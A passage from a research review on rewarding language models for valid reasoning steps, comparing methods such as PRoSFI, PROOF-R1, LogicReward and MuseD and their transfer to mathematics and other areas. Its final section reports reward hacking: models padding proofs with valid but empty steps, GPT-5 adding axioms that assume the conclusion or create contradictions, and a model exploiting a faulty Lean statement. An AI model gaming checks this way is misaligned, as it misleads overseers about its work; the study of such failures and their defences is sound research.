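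Models trained without step feedback can also correctly answer puzzles larger than those they trained on. Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Logic-RL*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on fewer than 5,000 puzzles with three to seven islanders, rewarding only the answer and the format. Accuracy on eight-islander puzzles rose from 1% to 67%. Chen, Zhou and Zhang's outcome-trained model, which copied this setup, reached 94.3%, but it used a different reinforcement learning algorithm and trained on about three times as many puzzles, counting repeats. Accuracy on larger puzzles may therefore depend heavily on the details of training. Xie and colleagues didn't measure whether the steps were valid.

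### How far gains in length extend

Adding one islander is a small change, and Saparov and colleagues examined deduction on unfamiliar problems more broadly in *Testing the General Deductive Reasoning Capacity of Large Language Models Using OOD Examples* (2023). "OOD" means "out of distribution", or unlike the examples a model has been given. Several newer studies control problem length more strictly, mostly outside formal logic and without step feedback.

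In *Composition Collapse* (2026), models had to chain facts together. Training on two- and four-step chains improved accuracy by 20 points on six-step chains but by only 7 on eight-step chains. Adding six-step chains to the training gave no further improvement at eight steps, whereas adding eight-step chains largely closed the gap. The models could evidently learn the longer chains, but training on shorter ones wasn't enough.

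*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of training with GRPO and an outcome reward. One model trained on single operations, such as inserting the number 4 at a given position in a list. Another trained on whole sequences of operations, in which an early mistake carries through to every later step. Both trained on problems of length 5 to 10 and were tested on problems of length up to 30.

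Training on single operations often made the model better at single operations but did little for sequences, especially those that mixed insertions and deletions. Training on sequences improved both. He and colleagues explain this partly by the accumulation of errors and partly by the fact that long sequences contain intermediate states that never appear in isolated exercises.

This is a reason to give feedback on steps inside complete arguments, as PRoSFI and PROOF-R1 do, and not on steps in isolation. Combining separate lines of reasoning is also likely to be a weak spot. He and colleagues' models did worst on tasks that split into branches and later combined the results, and even the model trained on such tasks got much worse as they grew. Many proofs have this shape, because a step often combines two conclusions that the model reached separately.

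Other results are more encouraging. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) uses Countdown puzzles, which involve combining given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. After training on puzzles with three or four numbers, a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved nearly 70% of five-number puzzles within 32 attempts. The researchers also removed every training puzzle with a solution of the form A/B + C or any longer form built on it, and the model still learned to produce such solutions. These solutions combined familiar operations in new ways but required no new operations.

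Transfer from long arguments to short ones can fail too. A model that can chain "all a are b", "all b are c" and "all c are d" should also be able to infer from the first two that all a are c. *Hybrid Models for Natural Language Reasoning* (2025) tested this with made-up words, so that the models couldn't rely on meaning. Models trained on simple inferences could make some more complex ones, but models struggled to extract simple inferences from complex ones. He et al. found the opposite pattern on their tasks, so transfer can't be assumed in either direction.

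### PROOF-R1 on ProofWriter and FOLIO

Zhang and colleagues took models trained on ProverQA and tested them on two other datasets without further training. This is a real test of transfer between datasets. They compared PROOF-R1 with the untrained model and with supervised fine-tuning on verified proofs from ProverQA. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

| Test set and training | Correct answers | Conclusion follows | Rule-verified |
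|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter, no training | 80.9% | 77.1% | 51.8% |
| ProofWriter, fine-tuning | 82.2% | 64.7% | 41.0% |
| ProofWriter, PROOF-R1 | 94.9% | 97.6% | 85.5% |
| FOLIO, no training | 88.9% | 64.5% | 38.9% |
| FOLIO, fine-tuning | 85.6% | 63.2% | 41.0% |
| FOLIO, PROOF-R1 | 90.9% | 82.6% | 59.7% |

ProofWriter tests only new wording, because Zhang and colleagues gave the model the same list of rules as in training. The gains are large on every measure. The percentages are consistent with a test of 150 problems with three responses each. If so, PROOF-R1 gave 63 more correct answers than the untrained model. Fine-tuning on verified proofs made the steps worse, so familiarity with the output format can't explain the improvement.

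FOLIO tests new wording and unseen rules together. Some of its proofs need rules about "all" and "some" that ProverQA's proofs never use. One allows a step from "Alex has access" to "someone has access", and another treats "not everyone has access" as equivalent to "someone lacks access". Zhang and colleagues extended their checker to recognize all seven of these rules.

They also grouped the steps by the rule each one named. The rule-verified rate improved at least as much for new rules, on which PROOF-R1 had never given feedback, as for the rules used in training. It rose from 34.9% to 63.1% for the new rules and from 39.7% to 58.9% for the others.

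But the prompt for FOLIO names and defines all seven new rules, so the model only had to apply them, not work out which inferences are valid. All seven were probably also in its earlier training data, since they are standard logic and the model already used them correctly about a third of the time before this training. The result supports the modest claim that practice in following one list of rules helps a model follow a longer list.

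The test was also small, with 51 problems and three responses to each. The rise in accuracy from 88.9% to 90.9% is a difference of three responses out of 153. The steps improved much more, but even after training, about 17% of conclusions didn't follow from accepted dependencies and 40% of steps failed the rule check. Zhang and colleagues report rates per step, so it is unknown how many FOLIO responses were valid throughout.

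As on ProverQA, the model received every premise as a formula, and the prover checked only the model's formal steps. The tests therefore do not show whether PROOF-R1 helps a model interpret unfamiliar prose.

The weaker Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct showed a different pattern on FOLIO. Its accuracy rose from 49.7% to 62.7%, but fine-tuning alone raised it to 58.2%. The model got better at naming the rule behind a step, with its rule-verified rate nearly doubling from 15.0% to 28.5%, but the share of its conclusions that were valid stayed at about 69%. On ProofWriter, that share rose from 66.4% to 73.0%.

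### The missing outcome-only comparison

Zhang and colleagues also trained models with GRPO and a reward for answers and format, and with their own version of PRoSFI. They report these models' results on ProverQA but not on FOLIO or ProofWriter, so it's unclear how much of the transfer comes from checking the steps and how much from reinforcement learning in general.

Fine-tuning is a poor substitute for this control. On ProverQA, the outcome reward brought Qwen3-8B much closer to PROOF-R1 than fine-tuning did.

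| Training of Qwen3-8B | Conclusion follows | Rule-verified |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on verified proofs | 83.0% | 63.9% |
| Reward for answers and format | 94.2% | 82.2% |
| PRoSFI | 95.1% | 89.3% |
| PROOF-R1 | 96.6% | 94.4% |

An outcome-trained Qwen3-8B might therefore have done well on ProofWriter too. This explanation is less plausible for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, at least when it comes to using rules, because the outcome reward lowered its rule-verified rate on ProverQA from 18.9% to 12.5%, while PROOF-R1 raised it to 41.2%.

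PRoSFI's tests have the opposite strength and weakness. They include an outcome-trained model, but they never leave the generator that produced the training problems.

### Rules or regularities of the generator

Using only one problem generator is risky because generated problems contain patterns unrelated to the rules of logic. Adding a rule to a problem can never make a provable statement unprovable, so statements tend to be provable more often in problems with many rules. A model can therefore beat chance just by answering "true" when the list of rules is long.

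*On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) showed how misleading this can be. The researchers generated simple logic problems with two programs. One picked facts and rules at random and then worked out the answer. The other chose which statements would be true and then picked facts and rules to fit. Either program could produce every problem of this type, and the same reasoning solves them all. The researchers trained the small language model BERT to answer true or false directly. The table shows its accuracy on problems that need six steps.

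| Training problems | Problems made the same way | Problems made another way |
|---|---|---|
| Rules chosen first | 95.5% | 57.3% |
| Answers chosen first | 99.0% | 69.2% |
| Both | 95.6% | 55.2% |

The last figure comes from a third program, a slight variation on the second. When Zhang, Li and colleagues set BERT's internal weights by hand so that it carried out the correct procedure, it solved every problem of up to ten steps, so the model was large enough for the task. Training on examples led it to learn something else. The researchers could balance the number of rules so that it no longer helped predict the answer, but they argue that countless other patterns also help predict it and that removing them all at once would take too much computation.

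BERT wrote no steps and learned only from answers. Step feedback partly prevents such shortcuts, because a model can't make a conclusion follow from its premises by counting rules. Regularities in the training problems could still affect which steps the model tries. In several ProverQA examples printed in the PRoSFI and PROOF-R1 papers, the irrelevant premises concern a second person. A model could learn to ignore every premise about anyone not named in the question. It might write only valid steps on ProverQA and still fail when asked whether Alex has access, if he has it only because his manager does.

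Xie and colleagues tested for a narrower problem, the memorization of particular puzzles. In one puzzle, Zoey says that Oliver is not a knight, and Oliver says that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave. Zoey is a knave and Oliver is a knight. If Zoey instead says that at least one of them is a knight, both turn out to be knaves. A model that has memorized the first solution will get the second puzzle wrong. Xie and colleagues made such changes to the training puzzles, and also changed the order of the statements, then calculated:

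memorization score = accuracy on training puzzles × (1 − share of solved puzzles still solved after the change)

A model that solves 90% of the training puzzles and still solves 80% of those after they are altered scores 0.18. During reinforcement learning, accuracy on new puzzles rose with little or no increase in this score. Fine-tuning the model on its own correct solutions raised the score quickly and improved accuracy only slightly. The reinforcement learning result is good evidence against memorized answers, but the altered puzzles follow the same patterns as the originals, so a model that relies on regularities in how the puzzles are generated could still solve them.

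To test whether a model has learned rules or only regularities in its training problems, a researcher can train it on problems from one generator and test it on problems from another, keeping the rules and the number of steps the same. A model that applies the rules should do about equally well on both, but BERT did not. Since a model can also guess answers, the test should measure whether the steps are valid, and it should include a model trained only on outcomes for comparison.

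PROOF-R1's results on ProofWriter come closest to this. A different program wrote ProofWriter's problems, and 97.6% of Qwen3-8B's conclusions on them followed logically. This is evidence that the model learned more than the patterns of ProverQA's generator. But the test didn't match the number of steps or include the outcome-trained model.

### A different kind of puzzle

Neither PRoSFI nor PROOF-R1 has been tested on the fourth kind of transfer. A direct test would give knights-and-knaves puzzles to a model trained with step feedback on ProverQA, without further training. These puzzles require the solver to assume that someone is a knight, derive a contradiction and drop the assumption. None of the rules in PROOF-R1's training list allows a temporary assumption, so success would be much stronger evidence than a higher score on FOLIO that the model's deductions are reliable in general.

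*Enigmata* (2025) could be used for a broader test of transfer. It contains 36 kinds of puzzle in seven categories, each with a program that generates problems of adjustable difficulty and another that checks solutions. A researcher could train a model with step feedback on some categories and test it on the rest, but would need a separate checker for the steps.

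## Transfer from logic to mathematics, common sense and open questions

A prover can check the reasoning in logic problems with little compute, but not in answers to most of the questions people ask a language model. Step feedback on logic problems would therefore be much more useful if it also improved reasoning about mathematics, everyday situations and questions with no agreed answer.

After a model is trained on logic with step feedback, its scores in mathematics and common sense can rise for reasons other than the feedback. Many kinds of training can teach a model to finish its answers, put them in the format a test expects and write longer chains of thought. To isolate the effect of step feedback, a researcher has to train two copies of the same model on the same problems for the same amount of time, changing only the reward, and then test both on problems for which neither received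 step feedback. Ideally the researcher would also repeat the training several times, since scores vary from run to run, and check the steps as well as the answers.

### LogicReward outside logic

One experiment by Xu and colleagues comes close to this standard. They trained one version of Llama 3.1 8B on data selected with LogicReward, which combines scores for the steps with the correctness of the answer, and another on data selected by the correctness of the answer alone. They tested both models on three benchmarks that were not in the training data, namely BBH (varied tasks that are hard for language models), GSM8K, and CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge).

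| Training | BBH | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.1% | 79.4% | 50.5% |
| Outcome reward | 55.3% | 81.8% | 62.4% |
| LogicReward | 58.3% | 82.4% | 64.1% |
| Share of LogicReward's gain that the outcome reward also produced | 63% | 80% | 88% |

Most of the improvement on all three benchmarks also came without step feedback. The step scores can account for at most the remaining 3.0, 0.6 and 1.7 points. The 0.6 points on GSM8K amount to about eight of the 1,319 test questions. In *CircuitLens*, Chen, Jiao and colleagues (2026) repeated GRPO runs on a 7-billion-parameter model three to five times with different random seeds. The standard deviation on GSM8K in their main experiments ranged from 0.6 to 2.7 points. They used a different training method, but their results suggest that LogicReward's lead on GSM8K could easily be due to chance.

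The lead on BBH is more convincing, but some BBH tasks are deduction puzzles, so part of the lead may come from transfer from one logic test to another.

Some of the training data also resembled CommonsenseQA. It included e-SNLI, which asks whether a statement about an everyday scene follows from a description of it, and the science questions of QASC. Xu and colleagues attribute the improvement on CommonsenseQA to writing out unstated assumptions. But the outcome reward alone accounted for 11.9 of the 13.6 points gained, so the prover's acceptance of those assumptions can't explain much of the improvement. All three benchmarks score only answers, so it is unknown whether the reasoning steps became more valid.

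### MuseD and the drop in mathematics

*Boosting Deductive Reasoning with Step Signals in RLHF* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that step feedback improved a model's performance in logic but may have harmed it in mathematics. Their program, MuseD, generates syllogism problems by working backwards from a conclusion, such as "all alphas are deltas". It splits the conclusion into two premises connected by a new term, and can then split those premises again. The finished problem might state that all alphas are betas, all betas are gammas and all gammas are deltas.

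To reach the conclusion, a model has to eliminate the connecting terms, here betas and gammas. The step score is the share of these terms it eliminates. A response that stops at "all alphas are gammas" scores 50%. The made-up terms prevent the model from relying on what it knows about the world.

The team used these scores to rank responses written by Llama 3 8B. They trained a reward model on pairs of better and worse responses, then trained the language model with PPO. In one version, the better response in each pair had to have a higher step score and an answer at least as good. In another, the ranking depended only on the answer. In a further version, the ranking also reflected wrong, irrelevant and repeated steps. Every reward model in the table was also trained on about 270,000 pairs of general responses.

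| How the logic responses were ranked | Step score on MuseD | Wrong steps per response | Average on five other logic tests | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No logic responses | 31.4% | 1.25 | 41.1% | 37.7% |
| Answer only | 34.7% | 0.81 | 44.5% | 41.4% |
| Steps and answer | 43.8% | 0.85 | 49.1% | 34.6% |
| Steps and answer, counting bad steps | 36.5% | 0.67 | 42.5% | 36.6% |

This is nearly a matched control, because both rankings used the same model and responses. But ranking by steps produced about 15,000 pairs and ranking by answers about 8,000, so the reward model trained on the step rankings had more logic data.

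Ranking by steps helped the model get further in its proofs and do better on other logic tests. It did not reduce the number of wrong steps per response compared with ranking by answers, although the share of wrong steps may have fallen because the model drew more correct conclusions. Using the number of wrong steps as feedback did reduce them, but the advantage on the other logic tests disappeared. Rewarding progress and rewarding the avoidance of wrong steps can therefore have quite different effects, even when both rewards come from the same step checker.

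On GSM8K, the model trained with step scores was 6.8 points behind the one trained on answers. Small changes in training moved the score almost as much, so this gap is not proof that the step scores did harm.

Replacing the logic problems used in PPO with others from the same generator raised the mathematics score from 34.6% to 38.2%, and ranking a mixture of prose and structured responses raised it to 43.4%. The test gave no worked examples, and the original model scored only 32.6%, so differences in how the models presented their answers may also have affected the scores. These results are still not evidence that step feedback on syllogisms helps with mathematics.

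### Two studies of training on logic

Two other studies trained models on logic and reported gains in mathematics, but neither isolates feedback on valid steps.

He, Rong and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reasoning Quality in Large Language Models through Enhanced Chain-of-Thought via RL*, reward a chain of thought for making the correct answer more likely. Their method, DRER, adds the following reward to one for the answer and format:

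reasoning reward = tanh(L₁ − L₀)

L₁ is the average log-probability the model gives to the correct answer's tokens after its chain of thought, and L₀ is the same average without the chain. Tanh keeps the reward between −1 and 1. If the answer is one token and the chain raises its probability from 50% to 90%, L₁ − L₀ is 0.59 and the reward is 0.53. DRER also reduces the advantage of unusually short or long responses.

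Like a rollout label, this reward measures usefulness, not validity.

He and colleagues used DRER to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on LogicTree, a set of generated problems that combine seven rules of inference. Accuracy on LogicTree rose from 13% to 60%. On the 2024 AIME competition, it rose from 12.8% to 16.5%, averaged over 32 attempts, or about one more correct answer per attempt at the 30 problems. The team also trained models without DRER, but on AIME they compared the DRER model only with the untrained one, so the gain could come from reinforcement learning in general. On PrOntoQA, whose problems resemble those in LogicTree, accuracy rose by only four points, so most of the 47-point gain on LogicTree did not carry over even to similar problems.

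Morishita, Morio and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Principled Synthetic Logic Corpus*, used supervised fine-tuning, with no reward at all. Their method, Additional Logic Training, has a model imitate 100,000 generated deductions of up to eight steps. The problems use about 50 rules of inference and random content, and many include misleading facts that almost support a conclusion. These are the results for Llama 3.1 70B:

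| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Logic, average | 57.4% | 66.1% |
| Mathematics, average | 60.0% | 63.3% |
| Programming, average | 46.2% | 52.4% |
| Everyday inference, average | 73.7% | 76.1% |
| BBH | 60.4% | 65.4% |
| CommonsenseQA | 81.2% | 82.5% |

The gains in mathematics were mostly on easier problems. On GSM8K with written reasoning but no worked examples, accuracy rose from 65.4% to 73.0%, while on the harder MATH problems it rose only from 23.7% to 24.4%.

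Morishita and colleagues also trained the model on other logic datasets. One with only two rules and a small vocabulary raised the model's average over all the tests from 60.0% to 60.4%, while the new dataset raised it to 64.4%. This is good evidence that the content of the logic data matters. It provides little evidence about step feedback, because the model only imitated correct deductions and received no feedback on its own steps.

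The training also needed a safeguard against forgetting, because the random facts in the problems are often false or meaningless. Without an optimizer that keeps the model close to its original weights, the trained models scored lower than the untrained ones.

### How easily mathematics scores rise

A model can improve at mathematics without training on logic or mathematics. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the training prompts and the reward separately, keeping the model, method and number of prompts the same. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts from mathematics, general knowledge or ordinary chat. The reward came either from checking the final answer or from a reward model trained on human preferences, which never saw a reference answer.

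| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | HumanEval (programming) | AlpacaEval (open-ended) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics | Correct answer | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% |

Chat training improved mathematics performance almost exactly as much as mathematics training did. An error analysis suggests that reasoning improved, not just formatting. Reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to about 20%, and correctly reasoned answers in the wrong format were already rare before training. Mathematics training still led by 2.6 points on the much harder AIME problems.

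No model in this study received step feedback. But if chat prompts can raise a mathematics score by nearly eight points, a similar rise after training on logic is weak evidence that the model has learned to deduce. Studies like those of DRER and Additional Logic Training would be more informative if they included a model trained on something unrelated to logic.

*When Domains Interact* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured transfer in several directions. Each run used GRPO with outcome rewards to train the same base model on 5,000 problems from one of four areas. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, between the first and last training steps.

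| Training problems | MATH500 | GPQA (science) | Knights and knaves | Other puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Knights and knaves | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Other puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Training on knights-and-knaves puzzles appears to help with mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics does, while mathematics training helps little with the puzzles. Yang and colleagues suggest that the base model had already been trained on a lot of mathematics but few logic puzzles, and that any reinforcement learning can bring out the mathematics it has learned.

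Much of the apparent transfer may simply come from the model learning to give usable answers, which it was probably failing to do at first. It began at about 40% on MATH500, whereas Yin and colleagues measured 71.6% for the same untrained model. Training on knights and knaves raised its score to 60.6%, still well below 71.6%. On GPQA, whose questions have four options, it rose from 8.1% to 21.5%, but guessing would score about 25%.

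Training in one area can also make a model worse in another. In separate experiments, Yang and colleagues trained models on two areas in sequence. A model trained on science scored 38.3% on science questions, but this fell to 25.4% after further training on mathematics. Training on science before logic reduced the logic score from 88.1% to 80.5%. Training on a mix of mathematics, science and logic problems avoided these losses and raised the logic score to 95.4%.

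The direction of transfer varies between studies. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a survey, reports an experiment in which mathematics training raised scores on logic puzzles by 13.35 points and lowered programming scores by 3.23 points. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, mathematics training raised the HumanEval programming score by 24 points. Developers therefore can't assume that improving reasoning in one area won't harm performance in others.

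### A comparison in which only the reward changed

*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues, 2026) compares two rewards on the same model, problems and method. The problems are false mathematical claims, made by removing a condition from a true theorem, and the model has to find a counterexample. To illustrate, the theorem "every prime number greater than 2 is odd" becomes false without "greater than 2", and the counterexample is 2.

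A program checks whether the proposed object meets each remaining condition and whether it violates the conclusion. One reward gave partial credit:

- up to 0.25 for the share of conditions met
- 0.65 for violating the conclusion
- 0.10 for the correct format

The first reward also subtracted 0.30 if the model replied that there was no counterexample. The second gave credit only for violating the conclusion. Both penalized replies the program could not read. In the illustration, 7 is prime but also odd, so it is not a counterexample. It would earn 0.35 under the first reward and nothing under the second.

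Both rewards raised the share of correct counterexamples from 30% to 50%. Zouak and colleagues then gave the models true theorems, using the same style of prompt as in training. The model trained with partial credit recognized 34% of them as true, and the other recognized 65%. When the prompt asked directly whether each theorem was true, they recognized 73% and 84%, respectively.

Zouak and colleagues attribute the difference to partial credit. This is plausible, because true theorems also have many examples that meet their conditions, and the model had learned under the first reward that offering one earns some credit. The penalty for finding no counterexample may also have contributed, since it discourages the correct reply to a true theorem.

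The experiment tested partial credit for answers rather than feedback on reasoning steps, but it shows that two rewards can produce equal scores on the training task and very different behavior outside it. It also illustrates how a habit can spread. Before reinforcement learning, the model had been trained to imitate solutions that always contained a counterexample, and its recognition of true theorems had fallen from 27% to zero on prompts in the training style.

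### Transferring the judge

A developer could also transfer the judge instead of the reasoning model. A prover would first label the steps in problems that it can check. The developer would then train a process reward model on the text of those labeled steps and use it to judge reasoning in other subjects. The reasoning model would receive feedback in the new subject, so it would not have to carry over the skill from logic.

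FoVer, as Zouak and colleagues describe it, collects step labels from Z3 and Isabelle. Unlike rollout labels, these labels depend on validity. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), automatically generated step labels can still be worse than those from people or language models, but keeping only the labels that several methods agree on makes them more reliable.

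A judge trained on accurate labels may still fail on other kinds of problems, because it might learn which phrases tend to appear in valid steps of generated logic problems instead of what makes a step valid. *VeriBound* (2026) studies mathematical bounds on how well judges trained with formal tools generalize. Such bounds normally assume that new problems come from the same source as the training problems, so they don't establish whether a judge trained on logic can assess an argument about medicine or law.

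VersaPRM narrows the gap by training one judge on steps from several subjects, but its standard is less precise because its labels don't measure validity alone. A developer can use exact labels from a narrow domain, rougher labels from a wider one, or both.

Li and colleagues' reward models provide some evidence about models that judge whole responses. A reward model trained only on general responses picked the better of two logic responses 54% of the time, barely above chance. Adding the pairs ranked by steps and answers to the training data raised this to 79%, but the score on the reasoning part of RewardBench, a general test of reward models, fell from 72.3% to 69.7%. The reward model had become better at assessing syllogisms but not other reasoning.

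Transfer between closely related subjects looks easier. The process reward model that Lightman and colleagues trained on MATH problems was also good at choosing answers on science exams. Unlike arguments about contracts or historical events, those exams involve many of the same calculations as the training problems.

### From formal proofs to written ones

Training in Lean might improve the proofs that a model writes in ordinary language. Lean rejects a proof that omits a case or uses a theorem without meeting its conditions, so the model might learn to avoid these faults, which are also common in ordinary-language proofs.

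Training on Lean proofs may not improve a model's reasoning in prose. A single Lean tactic can carry out a long calculation automatically, so the model may never practise writing the explanation that a human reader needs. Lean proofs also look very different from prose, and a model could treat the two as separate tasks.

No published experiment seems to have tested this directly. Kim and Yun, for example, tested their models only on Lean proofs.

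The closest evidence comes from the counterexample study, which trained models using a program's checks on mathematical objects. Zouak and colleagues report that the training carried over to GSM8K and MATH-500, but these benchmarks check only final answers. A proper test would train two copies of a model on the same theorems, one rewarded using Lean's checks and the other using a different reward. Mathematicians would then grade their written proofs of new theorems without knowing which model wrote them.

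### A general skill or separate habits

Reasoning skill could be general because the validity of an inference depends on its form, not its subject matter. "If P then Q" and "P" imply "Q" whether P is about engineers, triangles or imaginary stars. Morishita and colleagues argue that a model trained only on familiar content could learn a narrower rule, such as one that works only for sentences about the Earth. Training on problems with random content rules out such narrow rules. The model also doesn't need to practise every valid inference in first-order logic, because they can all be built from a small set of basic rules.

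The paper's own experiments provide only mixed support for this. Reducing the vocabulary of the training problems from about 100,000 words to 100 left the 8-billion-parameter model's average on logic at 52.2% and lowered its average on mathematics only from 43.2% to 43.1%. Varied content may have made so little difference because the model had already learned from its original training that the words don't matter.

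The opposing argument is that recognizing a valid step is only a small part of reasoning. A mathematician has to choose a useful step from the many valid ones, which takes knowledge of the subject. On this view, logic training teaches a model to handle certain kinds of problem, and it helps with other problems only if they are similar.

The results from MuseD fit this view. When Li and colleagues increased the number of logic problems in PPO from about 6,600 to 20,000, the step score on MuseD rose from 43.8% to 49.9%, but the average on the other logic tests fell from 49.1% to 42.3%. If the extra training had strengthened a general skill, both scores should have risen.

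Both views could be partly right. A model might learn to apply a rule correctly in any subject and still not know which rule to apply. Step feedback would then make its mathematical reasoning more valid without necessarily producing more correct answers. Most of the studies above would miss such an improvement because they scored only final answers.

### Vague and uncertain premises

The two views make different predictions about questions whose premises don't settle the answer. In an example from Xu and colleagues, the premises are that legislators who steal government funds are suspended from office and that a certain legislator has stolen such funds. The question is whether she went to prison. A careless model answers "no" because suspension is not imprisonment. The correct answer is "uncertain", since neither premise is about prison.

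A model that has learned validity in general should identify a missing premise in any subject and state what it would have to assume. A model that has only learned habits from logic problems may miss the gap when the wording is unfamiliar, or apply those habits where they don't fit. For example, after training with step scores, Li and colleagues' model sometimes rejected all five options on a law school admission test as wrong.

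A test should therefore include questions that the premises settle and questions that they don't. A model that had learned a general skill would improve on both, whereas one that had only become more cautious would improve on the unsettled questions but reject more valid conclusions.

Uncertain premises raise a further difficulty, because a valid argument can have an improbable conclusion. If a conclusion follows from its premises, it can be false only when at least one premise is false, which gives an upper limit on the risk:

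P(conclusion false) ≤ P(premise 1 false) + … + P(premise n false)

If a valid argument has two premises that are each 95% certain, its conclusion is at least 90% certain. With ten such premises, that lower bound falls to 50%. Any assumption a model adds to make a step valid counts as another premise. A prover accepts both arguments as valid, so feedback on validity alone does not teach a model to account for the accumulated uncertainty.

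Vague words cause the same problem. Suppose that anyone who joined the company one day before a recent recruit is also a recent recruit. Each use of this premise seems harmless, but 10,000 valid steps lead to the conclusion that someone who joined 27 years ago is a recent recruit. A person would reject the conclusion and question the premise. Feedback that treats the premises as given cannot reward a model for doing so.

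Many open questions also have no answer key, so the outcome part of the reward is missing. Xu and colleagues trained a model without it, using the remaining step scores. That model averaged 64.3% on their eight datasets, compared with 63.3% when the reward was based on the model's confidence and 62.3% when it came from a trained reward model. These leads are small, and the datasets do have definite answers, which the researchers withheld from the reward.

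Yin and colleagues found that the choice of reward mattered much more for open-ended requests than for mathematics. Models trained only on checks of the final answer scored at most 35.1% on AlpacaEval, compared with 61.2% for the model trained on chat using a reward model. AlpacaEval uses a language model to judge which response is better overall, so it rewards qualities such as helpfulness and does not measure whether an argument is valid. Persuasive but invalid reasoning could score well, and a valid argument could score badly if it doesn't address what the person wanted to know.

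## Passing the check without reasoning better

A model can earn a high step score without reasoning any better. It may write steps that pass the check but don't help answer the question. It may also write a valid argument that has little to do with how it reached its answer.

### Valid steps that add nothing

In the question about whether Alex has access, all of these conclusions pass a validity check:

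- Alex is an engineer. (This restates premise 2.)
- Alex is an engineer and not a manager. (This joins premises 2 and 3.)
- Alex is an engineer or a pilot. (A model can keep adding professions indefinitely.)

Whether such steps raise the reward depends on how it combines the step scores. Suppose a response has four steps, one of them invalid. If the reward is the share of valid steps, the response scores 75%, and adding 16 restated premises raises this to 95% without fixing the error. If every step has to be valid, padding doesn't raise the score, but a response that restates one premise and then stops gets the full reward. PRoSFI also requires a correct answer, so padding gains nothing. PROOF-R1's progress check rejects restated premises, but it still rewards joining two premises that the answer doesn't need.

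Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, saw models learn to pad their reasoning. They trained small models to answer questions about a supplied passage. Rewarding one model only for correct answers had made its answers more faithful to the passage but its chains of thought less faithful. They therefore had a separate checking model score each sentence in the chain 1 if it was faithful to the passage and −1 if it was not. If the final answer was wrong, every sentence received −1.

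The models began to write sentences that were correct but added no information. One question was whether the director of *Wild City* or the director of *Codine* was born earlier. The model wrote repeatedly that Ringo Lam directed *Wild City* and Henri Colpi directed *Codine*. It included both men's dates of birth but never compared them. The checking model tested for agreement with the passage rather than deductive validity, but a prover would accept the same kind of repetition.

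The remedy lowers the reward for a correct sentence that closely resembles an earlier one. For each sentence, a program finds the most similar earlier sentence. If the similarity is above 0.9, the program subtracts 0.2 from the reward for each time the chain has repeated that earlier sentence. The reward is 0.8 for the first repetition, 0.6 for the second and zero for the fifth. Another penalty covers repeated sequences of words. Nie and colleagues removed each penalty in turn from the training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model and averaged the results over five datasets.

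| Training | Answers faithful to the passage | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Both penalties | 79.8% | 62.3% |
| Without the penalty for similar sentences | 77.9% | 61.1% |
| Without the penalty for repeated wording | 74.1% | 54.7% |

The penalty for similar sentences improved the averages by only one or two points, and scores on a single dataset typically varied by about one point between runs. The simpler penalty for repeated wording mattered more.

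A similarity test also misses true but irrelevant sentences that resemble nothing earlier in the chain, and it may mistake a useful step for a repetition if the step differs from an earlier sentence only by a "not".

### Premises that contradict each other

If a step's premises contradict each other, every conclusion follows from them, so a validity check passes any conclusion. Suppose the question about Alex has two more premises, that contractors don't have access and that Alex is a contractor. Premises 1 and 2 imply that he has access, and the new premises imply that he doesn't. A step that cites all four can conclude that Alex is the chief executive, or that he isn't. No situation makes all four premises true, so Z3 can't find a counterexample and the step passes.

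*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) reports such contradictions in seven of 203 problems from the FOLIO benchmark. In its experiment, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 had to translate logic problems into Lean and prove the answers. When the models did both at once, they usually reported failure instead of forcing a proof. When GPT-5 had to work from a fixed translation, it added its own axioms in 107 cases. Kim and colleagues analyzed 105 of these and found that 59 assumed the conclusion and 12 introduced a contradiction. The experiment involved no training, but a reward for accepted proofs would encourage models to add such axioms.

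*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes a model that exploited a contradiction in the formal statement of a competition problem. The problem concerned an infinite word that repeats with a minimal period N. The Lean translation assumed that no number smaller than N was a period, but it failed to exclude 0, and every word trivially repeats after 0 letters. The model derived a contradiction from this assumption and so proved the theorem without addressing the problem. Lean correctly accepted the proof, because the error was in the translation.

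The obvious defence is to check whether the premises contradict each other. *DeepSeek-Prover* (2024) had its model try to prove "False" from the hypotheses of each translated statement, and discarded the statement if the model succeeded. In *Beyond LLM Judge*, Mei and Douglas (2026) replace the goal of a finished proof with a meaningless one and check whether the proof still works. They introduced this test after a language model approved a theorem with contradictory hypotheses.

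Mei and Douglas combined the test for contradictions with numerical checks and a language model's review. On 471 statements about special functions, 4.8% of the statements that passed were wrong, compared with 15.7% for GPT-5.5 alone. But the combination also rejected 45% of the correct statements, and these figures don't separate the effect of the test for contradictions from that of the other checks.

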